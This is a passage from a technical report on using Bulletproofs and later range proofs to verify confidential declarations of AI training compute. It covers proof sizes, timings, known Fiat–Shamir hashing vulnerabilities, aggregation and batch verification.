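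L = ⟨e_lo, g_hi⟩ + ⟨f_hi, h_lo⟩ + ⟨e_lo, f_hi⟩Q
R = ⟨e_hi, g_lo⟩ + ⟨f_lo, h_hi⟩ + ⟨e_hi, f_lo⟩Q.

The verifier replies with a random u. The prover folds each vector onto itself, giving e* = u·e_lo + u⁻¹·e_hi and f* = u⁻¹·f_lo + u·f_hi. The public lists fold with the powers of u reversed, giving g* = u⁻¹·g_lo + u·g_hi and h* = u·h_lo + u⁻¹·h_hi. The verifier computes P* = u²L + P + u⁻²R. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

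P* = ⟨e*, g*⟩ + ⟨f*, h*⟩ + ⟨e*, f*⟩Q,

because the terms in which u cancels reproduce P, and those with u² or u⁻² are the ones in L and R.

The toy vectors, without blinding, are e = (−1, −1, −2, −2) and f = (6, 14, 25, 59), with inner product 14 modulo 101. The cross products are ⟨e_lo, f_hi⟩ = −84, which is 17, and ⟨e_hi, f_lo⟩ = −40, which is 61. Suppose the verifier picks u = 5. Its inverse is 81, or −20, since 5 × 81 = 405 is one more than a multiple of 101. Folding gives

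e* = 5·(−1, −1) − 20·(−2, −2) = (35, 35)
f* = −20·(6, 14) + 5·(25, 59) = (5, 15).

Their inner product is 700, or 94 modulo 101. With u² = 25 and u⁻² = −4, the verifier computes 14 + 25 × 17 − 4 × 61 = 195, which is also 94 modulo 101.

A prover with a false claim would need cross terms that cancel the error, but it must send L and R before it sees u, and any given pair works for only a few values of u. The security proof formalizes this with a thought experiment in which someone rewinds the prover to just after it sent L and R and gives it a different u. Correct answers for four suitable values of u are enough to compute vectors e and f with the claimed inner product. A prover that succeeds often must therefore know such vectors, unless it can solve the discrete logarithm problem.

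Another round reduces the toy vectors to one entry each. The prover sends those two numbers, and the verifier checks them. In a 64-bit proof, each vector shrinks from 64 entries to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1, which takes log2(64) = 6 rounds. The prover sends 12 group elements and two numbers instead of 128 numbers. A 2016 argument by Bootle and co-authors needed 6·log2(n) elements, compared with 2·log2(n) here. *Bulletproofs*, an announcement by Blockstream, a Bitcoin company involved in the work, also describes this saving.

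### Counting the elements

| Part of the proof | Group elements | Numbers modulo p |
|---|---|---|
| Vector commitments A and S | 2 | 0 |
| Coefficient commitments T₁ and T₂ | 2 | 0 |
| Opened value t̂ and blindings τ and μ | 0 | 3 |
| L and R from each halving round | 2·log2(n) | 0 |
| Final entries of the two vectors | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 2·log2(n) + 4 | 5 |

The proof contains 2·log2(n) + 9 elements in total. With n = 64, that is 21 elements, or 672 bytes at 32 bytes each. Bünz and colleagues report slightly larger sizes for their own software, 675 bytes in one place and 688 in another, because a point on the curve they used takes 32 bytes plus one bit.

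Halving works only if n is a power of two, so the example's 54-bit limit has to use n = 64. A raw FLOP count against the same limit needs 84 bits, padded to 128. The extra halving round brings the proof to 23 elements, or 736 bytes. The additional 64 bytes hardly matter, but the computation roughly doubles.

### The verifier's work

The proof is short, but verifying it still takes a lot of computation. The verifier folds the lists g and h in every round, which takes a total of about 4n multiplications of a group element by a number. According to Blockstream, the first analysis found that checking a 64-bit proof would take more than 200 such multiplications, which would have made it slower than checking the older range proofs.

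Most of this work can wait until the end. In the 4-bit case with challenges u₁ and u₂, two foldings reduce the list g to the single element

u₁⁻¹u₂⁻¹g₁ + u₁⁻¹u₂g₂ + u₁u₂⁻¹g₃ + u₁u₂g₄.

The coefficients are ordinary numbers, which take little computation to multiply. The verifier can therefore compute them all first and form the sum once, without calculating any of the intermediate lists. It can also merge its two remaining equations by multiplying one by a random number and adding it to the other. The check then becomes a single sum of 2n + 2·log2(n) + 7 terms, each a group element times a number, or 147 terms for 64 bits.

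Cryptographers call such a sum a *multi-exponentiation*, after the notation in which vG is written as a power. Standard algorithms compute the sum much faster than computing each term separately, because the terms can share intermediate results. The number of group operations grows roughly as n/log n, but the verifier's total work is still linear in n, because each of the 2n public elements needs its own coefficient, which depends on the challenges. According to Stanford University's *Bulletproofs* project page, a SNARK is quicker to verify.

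### Measured times

Gopalakrishna (2026) measured how long this takes on modest hardware, a single virtual processor core with a reported clock speed of 2.1 GHz. The Bulletproofs implementation was the dalek project's Rust library, which uses the ristretto255 group. Gopalakrishna compared it with a simple *sigma protocol*, an exchange of commitment, challenge and response. This baseline commits to each bit separately and proves that each bit is 0 or 1. The times are medians from one logged run.

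| Bits | Bulletproof size | Prove | Verify | Baseline size | Baseline prove | Baseline verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 480 bytes | 1.9 ms | 0.42 ms | 7.1 KB | 191 ms | 194 ms |
| 16 | 544 bytes | 3.3 ms | 0.62 ms | 14.1 KB | 362 ms | 376 ms |
| 32 | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.02 ms | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms |
| 64 | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.78 ms | 56.5 KB | 1.45 s | 1.50 s |

Consistent with the theory, doubling the number of bits adds 64 bytes to a Bulletproof and nearly doubles the proving time, while the baseline doubles in size.

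The ratio between the engines is much less informative. At 64 bits, the baseline takes more than 800 times as long to verify, but it is about 300 lines of pure Python written for people to read and audit, while the dalek library is optimised Rust. The baseline's proofs are also 84 times as large, but even that overstates the difference between the protocols. Bünz and colleagues count 4n + 1 elements for a bit-by-bit sigma protocol, which is about 8.2 kilobytes for 64 bits, or 12 times the size of a Bulletproof. The rest of the gap must come from how the baseline stores its proofs.

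Bünz and colleagues' C implementation took 29 milliseconds to prove a 64-bit range and 3.9 milliseconds to verify the proof, on one thread of a laptop processor held at 2 GHz. The 2026 measurements used a different processor and curve, so the comparison is rough, but both sets of figures are in milliseconds.

For the example fleet with trusted meters, proving the headroom after 60 days of computation would take about 12 milliseconds. If the operator makes the commitments itself and needs 4,097 range statements, separate 64-bit proofs would total 2.75 megabytes and take 47 seconds to generate and 7 seconds to verify on the same machine. That is already practical, and putting many values in one proof eliminates nearly all of the 2.75 megabytes.

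### Assumptions

Soundness depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard. Anyone who knew a non-trivial relation between the public elements G, H, Q and the lists g and h could open the same vector commitment in two ways. Finding such a relation among randomly chosen elements is as hard as computing a discrete logarithm. The setup is transparent, so anyone can confirm that nobody chose the elements to have a relation they already knew.

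The non-interactive version also assumes that the hash function behaves like a *random oracle*, an idealised function whose output on any new input is completely random. No real hash function is a random oracle, but cryptographers have long relied on this assumption.

A quantum computer could forge range proofs, just as it could open commitments to false values, but the committed totals would stay hidden. Bünz and colleagues consider undetectable forgery worse than lost privacy for a currency, so they describe a variant in which the prover also publishes γG. The commitment then cannot be opened to two different values, but its secrecy depends on the discrete logarithm problem.

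The standard version seems better for compute declarations. A proof that a developer files and dates before such machines exist stays convincing afterwards, but a total may remain commercially or militarily sensitive for decades. The exception is a commitment that the developer must open, or add to a cumulative total, many years later, because by then the developer might be able to open it to a false value.

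### What goes into the hash

In the Fiat–Shamir version, the prover generates the challenges itself by hashing. It obtains y and z after fixing A and S, x after fixing T₁ and T₂, and each u after fixing that round's L and R. Soundness depends on the prover fixing these values before it knows the challenge. If the hash leaves out a value, the prover can choose that value afterwards to suit the challenge.

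Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) states that the hash must cover every public value in the statement and every public value the prover computes during the proof. For a compute declaration, the statement includes C_v, the limit B, the width n, the reporting period, the filer's identity and the list of counters.

Hashing C_d doesn't tie the proof to a particular limit B, even though C_d is calculated from B. Raising B by k units and adding kG to C_v leaves C_d unchanged, so the same proof would verify for the new pair. A company could take a rival's proof for the 10^25 limit, shift the commitment, and file it as its own proof for 10^26 without knowing the total behind it. If the hash omits the period, a developer can submit last quarter's commitment and proof again. If it omits the list of counters, a proof for one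 building could pass as a proof for another, because a sum of commitments doesn't show which accelerators went into it.

Gopalakrishna tested this kind of protection by resubmitting valid proofs with a different request number and with a different version of the policy, and the verifier rejected both. The verifier supplies a new request number each time. A regulator could similarly issue each filer a fresh random number for every reporting period.

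### Frozen Heart

The original Bulletproofs paper mistakenly recommended computing y and z from A and S alone, without the commitment to the secret value. The security firm Trail of Bits found the mistake and disclosed it in April 2022 under the name Frozen Heart, along with similar errors in other proof systems. Three of the seven software projects it found to be affected were implementations of Bulletproofs.

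Trail of Bits' *The Frozen Heart vulnerability in Bulletproofs* (2022) explains that a dishonest prover can therefore make a proof for a number inside the range and choose the commitment last. Only one of the verifier's equations involves the commitment, so the prover can solve that equation for it. The proof then verifies, even though the commitment holds a random number that is almost certainly far outside the range.

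Bünz and colleagues corrected the paper, where they now advise hashing the statement and recommend an established library for the task. The error had been in the paper for more than four years when it was listed in MITRE's standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as *CVE-2022-29566* (2022). The entry attributes the error to the paper and names no product or vendor.

In April 2023, after the correction had been published, the same firm found the mistake in Incognito Chain, a working system for confidential payments, according to Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* (2023). The developers wrote a fix within a day, though the first release containing it caused a temporary network outage. The case was worse than the earlier ones because Incognito Chain used aggregated proofs, where the mistake lets an attacker choose the false values rather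 than accept random ones.

How much this flaw would help a dishonest developer depends on who makes the commitments. If trusted meters have already signed theirs, the developer cannot choose C_d last, and the attack fails. A developer who submits a single total of its own choosing gains nothing from the attack, because it could simply commit to zero. The flaw matters most when an operator commits to 4,096 counters and aggregates the range proofs, because the operator could then include a large negative entry, which those proofs are supposed to exclude.

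### Solana's proof program

Two flaws in the Solana blockchain show that the rule is easy to break even in professionally audited software. Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof program checks proofs about encrypted balances. On 16 April 2025, a researcher reported that the program left some components of a proof out of the hash, which let an attacker create unlimited tokens. Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* notes that the code had already been audited. Engineers had a patch the next day, but then found a similar problem elsewhere in the code and needed a second patch.

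On 10 June, a researcher from zkSecurity reported a further omission. Solana's engineers disabled confidential transfers the next day and switched off the whole proof program on 19 June, pending more audits. According to Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025), hardly anyone was using confidential transfers yet. No known attack used either flaw.

zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* traces the June flaw to a sigma protocol for transfer fees, not to the range proof. In this protocol, the prover shows that one of two statements is true without revealing which, and supplies part of the challenge. Programmers normally don't hash challenges again, because they come from the verifier, and here they overlooked that the prover had supplied this part. The fix took one line of code. A later audit of the proof code, Code4rena's *Solana Foundation*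 (2025), found no problems of high or medium severity.

A forged compute declaration would be harder to notice than an attack on Solana's fees. On Solana, the receiver and a central authority can decrypt the amounts and would have seen the false ones. Only the developer can open its own compute commitments, so a regulator with a faulty verifier might never discover the forgery. Repairing the verifier would also change the hash inputs and therefore every challenge, so honest proofs already on file would no longer verify. Developers would have to keep their old totals and blindings to make new proofs.

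Trail of Bits recommends publishing test vectors, which are sample proofs from a correct implementation that every other implementation has to accept. Software that leaves a value out of the hash computes different challenges and fails the test. A regulator could include these samples in the filing standard.

Reusing audited code also requires care. zkSecurity audited Solana's proof library and found that the range-proof functions were insecure when used on their own, partly because they didn't hash all the parameters of the statement. This caused no problem within Solana because other parts of the system did the missing checks. A compute-reporting tool that reused only the range-proof functions would lack those checks.

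## Aggregating Bulletproofs across accelerators and sites

An operator that makes its own commitments has to prove a range for each of its 4,096 counters and for the headroom d. Separate Bulletproofs for all of them would take 2.75 megabytes. *Aggregation* lets the prover cover many values in one proof, and the proof for all 4,096 counters is 1,440 bytes. Checking that proof still takes several seconds, and a regulator with many reports to check would save more time with a separate technique, *batch verification*.

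### One vector for many values

Suppose the prover has m commitments C₁, …, C_m and wants to show that each committed value v_j lies between 0 and 2^n − 1. It writes the bits of all the values one after another in a single vector a_L of length mn and subtracts 1 from every entry to get a_R. The test that every entry is a bit works as before. The difference is that there are now m equations for the values, one for each block of n bits:

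⟨block j of a_L, w⟩ = v_j.

The challenge z merges these equations too. The prover multiplies the first by z², the second by z³, and so on up to z^(m+1).

If every equation had the same weight, an operator could hide a negative entry. For example, with two 4-bit counters and arithmetic modulo 101, the operator could commit to 17 and −2, which are both out of range, and fill the two blocks with the bits of 15 and 0. Both equations would be false, but their errors, −2 and +2, would cancel when added. With the weights z² and z³, the combined error is 2z³ − 2z², which is zero for only one non-zero z, z = 1. In general, errors in m counters can cancel for at most m − 1 non-zero values of z. For 4,096 counters, the errors can cancel for at most 4,095 of about 7×10^75 possible values.

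The rest of the protocol needs only small changes. The right-hand vector, which contained z²w for a single value, now contains z²w in the first block, z³w in the second, and so on. The correction term becomes

δ(y, z) = (z − z²)(1 + y + … + y^(mn−1)) − (z³ + z⁴ + … + z^(m+2))(2^n − 1),

and the verifier checks

t̂G + τH = z²C₁ + z³C₂ + … + z^(m+1)C_m + δ(y, z)G + xT₁ + x²T₂.

As a small example, the 2-bit values 3 and 1 give the vector a_L = (1, 1, 1, 0), with each value's lowest bit first. With y = 3, z = 2 and no blinding, the left vector is (−1, −1, −1, −2) and the right vector is (6, 14, 26, 43). Their inner product is −132, which equals z²·3 + z³·1 + δ, since the first two terms sum to 20 and δ is −152.

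The prover still sends one each of A, S, T₁ and T₂, and one set of the five numbers. Only the halving argument gets longer, because it starts from vectors of length mn and takes log2(n) + log2(m) rounds. The proof has 2·log2(n) + 2·log2(m) + 9 elements, so doubling the number of values adds two elements, or 64 bytes.

### Measured savings

Gopalakrishna measured aggregates of 64-bit values on the single processor core used for the earlier timings.

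| Values | One aggregate | Separate proofs | Verify aggregate | Verify separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 672 bytes | 672 bytes | 1.8 ms | 1.8 ms |
| 2 | 736 bytes | 1,344 bytes | 2.9 ms | 3.6 ms |
| 4 | 800 bytes | 2,688 bytes | 4.3 ms | 7.1 ms |
| 8 | 864 bytes | 5,376 bytes | 7.4 ms | 14.2 ms |
| 16 | 928 bytes | 10,752 bytes | 13.7 ms | 28.5 ms |

The two-value row applies to a developer that publishes a single total and must prove ranges for both v and d. For sixteen values, the aggregate proof is less than a tenth of the size of the separate proofs but takes about half as long to check. The time falls less than the size because the verifier still needs a coefficient for each of the 2mn public elements. The final sum for the aggregate has 2,090 terms, compared with 2,352 in total for sixteen separate proofs. Most of the time saved comes from the algorithm for long sums, which takes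 less time per term as the sum grows.

Aggregation saves the prover almost no time. The sixteen-value aggregate took about 173 milliseconds to make, while sixteen single proofs at 11.5 milliseconds each would take 184. Gopalakrishna therefore suggests making aggregates in the background, and also points out that they make the audit trail coarser. If one counter in an aggregate is wrong, the operator has to redo the proof for all of them.

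### The example fleet

With trusted meters, the fleet needs no aggregation, because the 672-byte proof on d is enough. Checking that proof takes about 2 milliseconds, but checking the meters' signatures would take much longer. Bünz and colleagues measured 86 microseconds for checking one signature of a common type, so checking 4,096 would take about a third of a second.

When the operator makes the commitments, one aggregate proof for the 4,096 counters takes 1,440 bytes and the proof on d takes another 672. The total of 2,112 bytes is much smaller than the commitments, which take up 131 kilobytes. Bünz and colleagues found the same pattern for Provisions, the solvency protocol for Bitcoin exchanges. For an exchange with two million customers, aggregation would cut the range proofs from more than 13 gigabytes to under 2 kilobytes, while the commitments would still take up 62 megabytes.

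The verifier does much more work than the proof's size suggests. Each vector has 4,096 × 64 = 262,144 entries, so the final sum includes 524,288 public elements, plus the 4,096 commitments and a few dozen elements from the proof.

The verification time has to be estimated from smaller proofs. Scaling up Gopalakrishna's sixteen-value time in proportion gives 3.5 seconds. The largest aggregate that Bünz and colleagues timed had 512 values and took 764 milliseconds to verify, so one with eight times as many values would take 6.1 seconds. A reasonable estimate is therefore 3 to 6 seconds on one core. The same scaling gives 44 to 98 seconds for making the proof. Both times would be acceptable for a quarterly report.

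The operator can halve both times by using 32-bit counters. Each accelerator performs about 2.07×10^21 FLOP in 60 days, which fits in 32 bits when counted in units of 10^12 FLOP instead of 10^9. Rounding every hourly reading up to the next whole unit would overstate the fleet's total by less than a millionth. The limit in those units is 10^13, which needs 44 bits, so d would still need its own 64-bit proof.

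### Padding to powers of two

The number of counters, like the number of bits, must be a power of two. The example's 4,096 counters meet this requirement, but most fleets would not. An operator with 3,000 accelerators can add 1,096 commitments to zero, with zero blinding so that anyone can see they are padding. They don't affect the total, but the prover and the verifier do the same work as for 4,096 real counters. The operator can instead make one proof for 2,048 counters and another for the remaining 952 plus 72 zeros. The two proofs take 2,688 bytes instead of 1,440 but require a quarter less computation.

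Padding is also a reason to keep d out of the aggregate. Adding d as a 4,097th value would force the operator to pad the list to 8,192 values. Including d would save 608 bytes compared with a separate proof on d, but it would double the verifier's work.

Ready-made verifiers may set lower limits. The one on the Sui blockchain's developer test network, for which the same padding with zeros is suggested, limits the number of commitments times the number of bits to 512, which allows eight 64-bit counters per proof. The verifier in the Aptos blockchain's *ristretto255_bulletproofs* module accepts groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 commitments. With groups of 16, the example fleet would need 256 proofs totalling 238 kilobytes. A regulator running its own software would not need such limits.

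### Checking many reports at once

Aggregation is something the prover does. In batch verification, the verifier takes separate proofs, possibly from different companies, and checks them together. (Aptos' documentation calls an aggregated proof a "batch range proof", which invites confusion.)

Checking a Bulletproof means testing whether one long sum of group elements equals zero. To check several reports at once, a regulator multiplies each report's sum by a fresh random number, adds the results, and tests whether the total is zero. If two false reports had sums of X and −X, adding them directly would give zero and hide the errors. After the multiplication, they cancel only if the two random numbers are equal, which is very unlikely when the regulator draws them from a large range.

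Checking the reports together saves time because they share most of their elements. The check for a 64-bit proof has 147 elements, and 130 of them are public parameters that are the same for every report. The regulator adds up each shared element's coefficients across all reports, which is ordinary arithmetic, and multiplies each shared element once. Each report adds only 17 elements of its own, so the sum for 1,000 reports has 17,130 terms instead of 147,000.

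According to Blockstream's announcement of Bulletproofs, checking a batch of 1,000 proofs took 239 milliseconds, compared with 2.3 milliseconds for one proof alone. Checking 1,000 aggregates of eight values each took 588 milliseconds, or 74 microseconds per value. Tari, a cryptocurrency project with its own library for a later version of Bulletproofs, reports smaller reductions in verification time per proof, from 37% to 79% for batches of 2 to 256 proofs.

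The companies filing the reports must not be able to predict the random numbers, or they could arrange for their errors to cancel. The regulator should therefore choose the numbers after it has received all the proofs. Some software derives such numbers by hashing instead. In a March 2026 audit of Aptos' confidential payments, zkSecurity found that the code merges the equations within a single proof this way. The auditors considered this correct because the hash covers every element of the statement. They also considered it fragile, because a prover could forge proofs if a later change left an element out of the hash but kept it in the equations. A blockchain has a reason to accept this risk, since all its validators must reach the same answer, but a regulator can use random numbers.

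When a batch fails, the regulator still has to find the false report. It can do this by checking half of the batch, then half of whichever part contains the error, and so on. With one false report among 1,000, this takes about ten further checks, which in total take roughly as long as the original check.

Batching also changes the best way to prove the example fleet's counters. The table compares five options, with times estimated from the measurements Bünz and colleagues published for single proofs, aggregates and each additional proof in a batch.

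| Proofs for 4,096 counters | Total size | Terms in the sums | Estimated time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 single proofs, checked separately | 2.75 MB | 602,112 | 16 s |
| 4,096 single proofs, batched | 2.75 MB | 69,762 | 1.8 s |
| One aggregate | 1,440 bytes | 528,426 | 6.1 s |
| 64 aggregates of 64, checked separately | 68 KB | 530,304 | 7.3 s |
| 64 aggregates of 64, batched | 68 KB | 14,082 | 0.4 s |

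The single aggregate is by far the smallest but takes about fifteen times as long to check as 64 batched aggregates. The faster check is worth the extra 66 kilobytes, particularly as the commitments already take up 131 kilobytes. The operator can also make the 64 proofs in parallel on different machines and arrange them by building or site. If one site has to correct a counter, it redoes only the proof for the group containing that counter, and the operator then updates d.

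Larger groups would not make batch verification much faster. In the published measurements, the time per value to verify an additional proof is lowest at 128 values, at 76 microseconds, and rises to about 100 microseconds at 512 values. At these sizes, the shared elements account for little of the time, and the verifier still has to calculate a coefficient for every bit of every proof.

### Several owners

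So far we have assumed that one operator knows all the counters. If four companies each own 1,024 of the accelerators, they may not want to show one another their counters. Bünz and colleagues describe a protocol that lets them produce one aggregate proof without doing so.

One participant acts as the dealer. Each company computes its own A and S, using its portion of the public elements, and sends them to the dealer. The dealer adds them up, hashes the result to get y and z, and returns these to everyone. The companies then do the same for T₁ and T₂ and receive x. Finally, each company sends its blinded vectors and its shares of t̂, τ and μ, and the dealer combines them and runs the halving argument. For a 64-bit value, the blinded vectors take up 4 kilobytes. In another version, the companies also take part in the halving, which requires more rounds but less data.

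Aggregation across companies works because whether one company's value is in range does not depend on anyone else's value. No company learns the others' figures, since each contribution is part of its own zero-knowledge proof. Bünz and colleagues claim this security against participants who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages.

A joint proof has little benefit for compute reporting. Four separate aggregates would take 5,248 bytes, so combining them saves less than 4 kilobytes, and rival companies would have to be online together for several rounds. In a cryptocurrency, a joint proof also obscures who paid what, but a regulator normally wants to know who filed which figures.

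The joint proof also doesn't show that the four totals together are below B. It covers only values that individual companies know, and no company knows d. Nor can the companies assemble the bits of d from the bits of their own totals, because addition carries from one place to the next. In binary, for example, 3 is 0011 and 5 is 0101, but their sum is 1000, which has a top bit of 1 although both numbers have a top bit of 0.

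The simplest solution is to let a coordinator learn the combined total. Each company splits its total and its blinding into random pieces that add up to the original values, keeps one piece of each, and sends one piece of each to every other company. Each company then adds up the pieces it holds and gives the results to the coordinator. The coordinator learns only the combined total and the combined blinding, which it can check against the sum of the published commitments before making an ordinary 672-byte proof on d. The coordinator should probably be an outside auditor, because if there were only two companies and one was the coordinator, it could subtract its own total to find the other's.

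If nobody may learn the sum, the companies have to compute the bits of d jointly, with each holding only a random-looking share of every bit, and then construct the range proof from those shares. This is harder than the dealer protocol because the proof multiplies hidden values that no single company knows. General methods for such joint computations exist, but Bünz and colleagues warn that they may be inefficient and leave an efficient protocol for complicated statements as an open problem. A single 64-bit subtraction is a fairly small computation, so getting competitors to run the software together may be harder.

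A regulator could avoid the problem by dividing the limit into quotas. If each of the four companies proves that it used at most 2.5×10^15 units, their total cannot exceed 10^16, and they don't have to cooperate. In the example, each used about 2.1×10^15 and would pass. But a company that used 3×10^15 would fail even if the group's total was well under the limit.

### Confidential balances on Aptos

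The Aptos blockchain uses aggregated Bulletproofs for payments with hidden amounts. According to the security firm CertiK, users of its main network can choose to encrypt their balances and transfers of APT, the network's currency. Aptos's designers had to handle hidden numbers that other people add to, and an operator whose meters make the commitments is in the same situation.

The system splits each amount into 16-bit *chunks*, four for a transfer and eight for a balance. For each chunk v, it stores the Pedersen commitment P = vG + rH and a second element, R = r·ek, where ek is the owner's public encryption key. With the matching secret key, the owner can remove the blinding from P without knowing r, which leaves vG. The owner then has to search for v, which is fast for a 16-bit number but infeasible for an arbitrary 128-bit balance, so the system encrypts the chunks separately.

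In Aptos' *confidential_range_proofs* module, a single aggregated proof shows that every chunk is in range. Without this check, a user could write a balance of 65,531 as a high chunk of 1 and a low chunk of −5. The total would be right, but −5 modulo p is too large for any search to find. If all eight chunks are in range, the balance is between 0 and 2^128 − 1. By the size formula, four 16-bit chunks need a 672-byte proof, the same as one 64-bit value, and eight chunks need 736 bytes.

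A transfer includes one such proof for the amount and another for the sender's new balance. zkSecurity explains that these don't show that the new balance equals the old one minus the amount. A sigma protocol proves this equation. The range proofs are still needed because the equation also holds for negative numbers. Aptos' *Confidential APT* proposal gives prototype times of about 25 milliseconds to make the proofs for a transfer and 2 milliseconds to check them.

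Incoming payments make the chunks grow. Validators can add encrypted chunks but can't carry from one chunk to the next, because they don't know the values. Aptos' *Confidential Asset (CA)* documentation gives a limit of 2^16 incoming transfers, by which point a chunk may have reached 32 bits. After moving these payments into the main balance, the owner decrypts it, does the carrying and encrypts the result with new blindings. The owner also proves that the balance is unchanged and that every chunk fits in 16 bits again.

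The same method could help an operator whose meters are trusted. To make a range proof on d, the operator needs the sum of the blindings, so the meters would normally have to disclose theirs. If each meter also published R under the operator's key, the operator could decrypt the fleet total from the published data, commit to it again with its own blinding, and prove that the new commitment holds the same value. The meters would then not have to export or store any blindings. Adding the 16-bit chunks from 4,096 meters gives sums of at most 28 bits, which are still easy to decrypt.

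Aptos' aggregates have at most eight values each. With thousands of counters, the long sum is still the slowest part of verification. Boneh, Datta and colleagues (2025) instead commit to all the values as one vector.

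## Later range proofs on Pedersen commitments

An operator can switch to a different range proof without changing its commitments. The verifier still computes C_d = B·G − C_v, and the operator uses the new protocol to prove that d is in range. Since Bulletproofs appeared in 2018, cryptographers have published several alternatives that are shorter, quicker to verify, or both. Most still split d into digits, but others write it as a sum of squares. Hash chains are faster than either, but they need a different kind of commitment.

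### Bulletproofs+

The halving argument in Bulletproofs doesn't hide the prover's two vectors, so the prover has to blind them first. Most of the fixed part of the proof (S, T₁, T₂, t̂, τ and μ) comes from that step. Bulletproofs+ makes the halving argument itself zero-knowledge, so the prover can skip the separate blinding. *Comparing Bulletproofs+ and Bulletproofs*, an article that accompanies an implementation of Bulletproofs+, identifies this as the crucial difference between the two protocols.

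The new argument proves a *weighted* inner product, a₁b₁y + a₂b₂y² + … + a_nb_ny^n, where y is the challenge that stops errors in different bits from cancelling. In each round, the prover adds a random multiple of H to L and to R so that they reveal nothing. After the last round, each vector has a single entry, a and b. A Bulletproofs prover would now send both. A Bulletproofs+ prover picks random masks s and t, sends two more group elements, receives a challenge c, and replies with s + ca and t + cb. These look random, but the verifier can still use them to check the product, because

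(s + ca)(t + cb) = st + c(sb + ta) + c²ab,

and the two group elements have already fixed st and sb + ta.

The whole proof has 2·log2(n) + 3 group elements and three numbers. For 64 bits, that is 18 values totaling 576 bytes, 96 bytes less than a Bulletproof. Aggregated proofs are also 96 bytes smaller, so the proof for the example's 4,096 counters would take 1,344 bytes instead of 1,440.

Bulletproofs+ proofs are reliably smaller, but it is less clear whether they are also faster to make and verify. *Comparing Bulletproofs+ and Bulletproofs* reports that, on an Intel i7-5500U laptop processor, a single 64-bit proof took about 21% less time to make and 17% less to verify. The verification saving fell to 4.5% for an aggregate of 32 values on one of the two curves tested. But *SwiftRange*, by Wang, Chau and Liu, cites the Bulletproofs+ designers' own measurements, in which proving was 6.2%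 faster and verification 5.8% slower.

Proof size matters most to a blockchain, because it stores every proof permanently. Range proofs made up about 98% of the data on Grin, a small cryptocurrency, and Bulletproofs+ would have saved it about a megabyte a day. A regulator that received one proof from each of 1,000 companies every quarter would save only 96 kilobytes per quarter. Bulletproofs+ has a transparent setup and relies on the same security assumption as Bulletproofs. Monero has switched to it, so the protocol has been used daily with real money.

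### Bulletproofs++

A 64-bit number has only 16 digits in base 16. The example's headroom of 1,506,534,400,000,000 units, for instance, has the digits

0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 2, 15, 5, 15, 12, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

Using a larger base gives fewer digits, which should shorten the vectors, but each digit is harder to check. Testing whether x is a bit takes one multiplication, x(x − 1) = 0. The equivalent test for a base-16 digit, x(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 15) = 0, takes 15. A 64-bit number has sixteen base-16 digits, so checking them would take 240 multiplications, compared with 64 for its bits.

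Bulletproofs++ avoids this with a *reciprocal argument*. The prover commits to the digits and also to how often each value from 0 to 15 occurs among them. In the example, 0 occurs seven times, 5 three times, 15 twice, and 1, 2, 10 and 12 once each. The verifier then picks a random α, and the prover shows that the sum of 1/(α + digit) over all 16 digits equals

7/α + 1/(α+1) + 1/(α+2) + 3/(α+5) + 1/(α+10) + 1/(α+12) + 2/(α+15).

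An invalid digit, such as 16 or −2, would add a term on the left that has no counterpart on the right. The section on lookup tables explains why one random α is enough. The digits and counts stay hidden. Each digit now needs only one multiplication, to show that the prover computed its reciprocal correctly, so the proof needs 16 multiplications instead of 64.

Base 16 suits a 64-bit value because it balances the two lists, with 16 digits and 16 possible values for each digit. Base 256 would halve the number of digits, but the prover would have to commit to about 250 counts.

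Bulletproofs commits to both a_L and a_R, although a_R is just a_L minus 1. The condition x(x − 1) = 0 is equivalent to (2x − 1)² = 1, which only squares a single number. Bulletproofs++ generalises this idea and replaces the inner product of two vectors with a weighted sum of the squares of one vector's entries. The verifier then needs one list of public elements instead of two, which roughly halves its work.

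A 64-bit proof takes 416 bytes, or 13 elements, according to a post on Grin's forum, *New range proof scheme with 2.3x faster verification*. The reference implementation, written in C, took about 4 milliseconds to make a proof and 0.9 milliseconds to verify it, on one thread of an Intel i7-10510U laptop processor at 1.8 GHz. It was about five times as fast as Bulletproofs at proving and three times as fast at verifying, though some of the gap may come from differences between the software libraries.

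The gain should be larger for a fleet, because all the counters can share one set of counts. In base 256, each 64-bit counter has eight digits, so 4,096 counters have 32,768 digits but need only 255 counts (the number of zeros follows from the rest). The verifier's final sum would contain roughly 33,000 public elements, compared with 524,288 for a Bulletproofs aggregate. The estimated time for this sum should fall from 3–6 seconds to about a second or less. The published tests support this. With 32 values in an aggregate, Bulletproofs++ was five to six times as fast as Bulletproofs+ for both proving and verifying.

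The setup is again transparent, and the protocol supports aggregation and batch verification. Its main disadvantage is that it is newer. Christ and colleagues describe the original Bulletproofs as the most widely used range proof and note that a reliable library may matter more than a modest gain in speed.

### SwiftRange, FlashSwift and VeRange

SwiftRange verifies faster than Bulletproofs but has slightly longer proofs. It tests each bit with the expression x − x², so it too needs only one list of n public elements. For a 64-bit range, the verifier's sum has 81 terms instead of 147. Because of the squares, the prover has to send four cross terms in each halving round instead of two. The prover stops when the vectors have eight entries, because another round would not shorten the proof. The final proof has 23 elements, or 738 bytes.

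Wang and colleagues tested SwiftRange in Java on one thread of an Apple M1 Pro. A 64-bit proof took 550 milliseconds to make and about 98 milliseconds to verify. These times are a poor guide to what good software could achieve, since Gopalakrishna's Rust library verified an ordinary Bulletproof in under 2 milliseconds. The comparison with Bulletproofs in the same Java setting is more useful, and there SwiftRange was twice as fast at verifying and 1.37 times as fast at proving.

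Each doubling of the number of aggregated values adds four elements to a SwiftRange proof but only two to a Bulletproof, so aggregation favours Bulletproofs on size. A SwiftRange proof for 4,096 counters would take about 2,270 bytes. A later protocol, *FlashSwift*, removes the size penalty for a single 64-bit value.

The table compares these protocols with Bulletproofs for one 64-bit value. Each speed is a multiple of the Bulletproofs speed in the same set of tests.

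| Protocol | Size | Proving speed | Verification speed |
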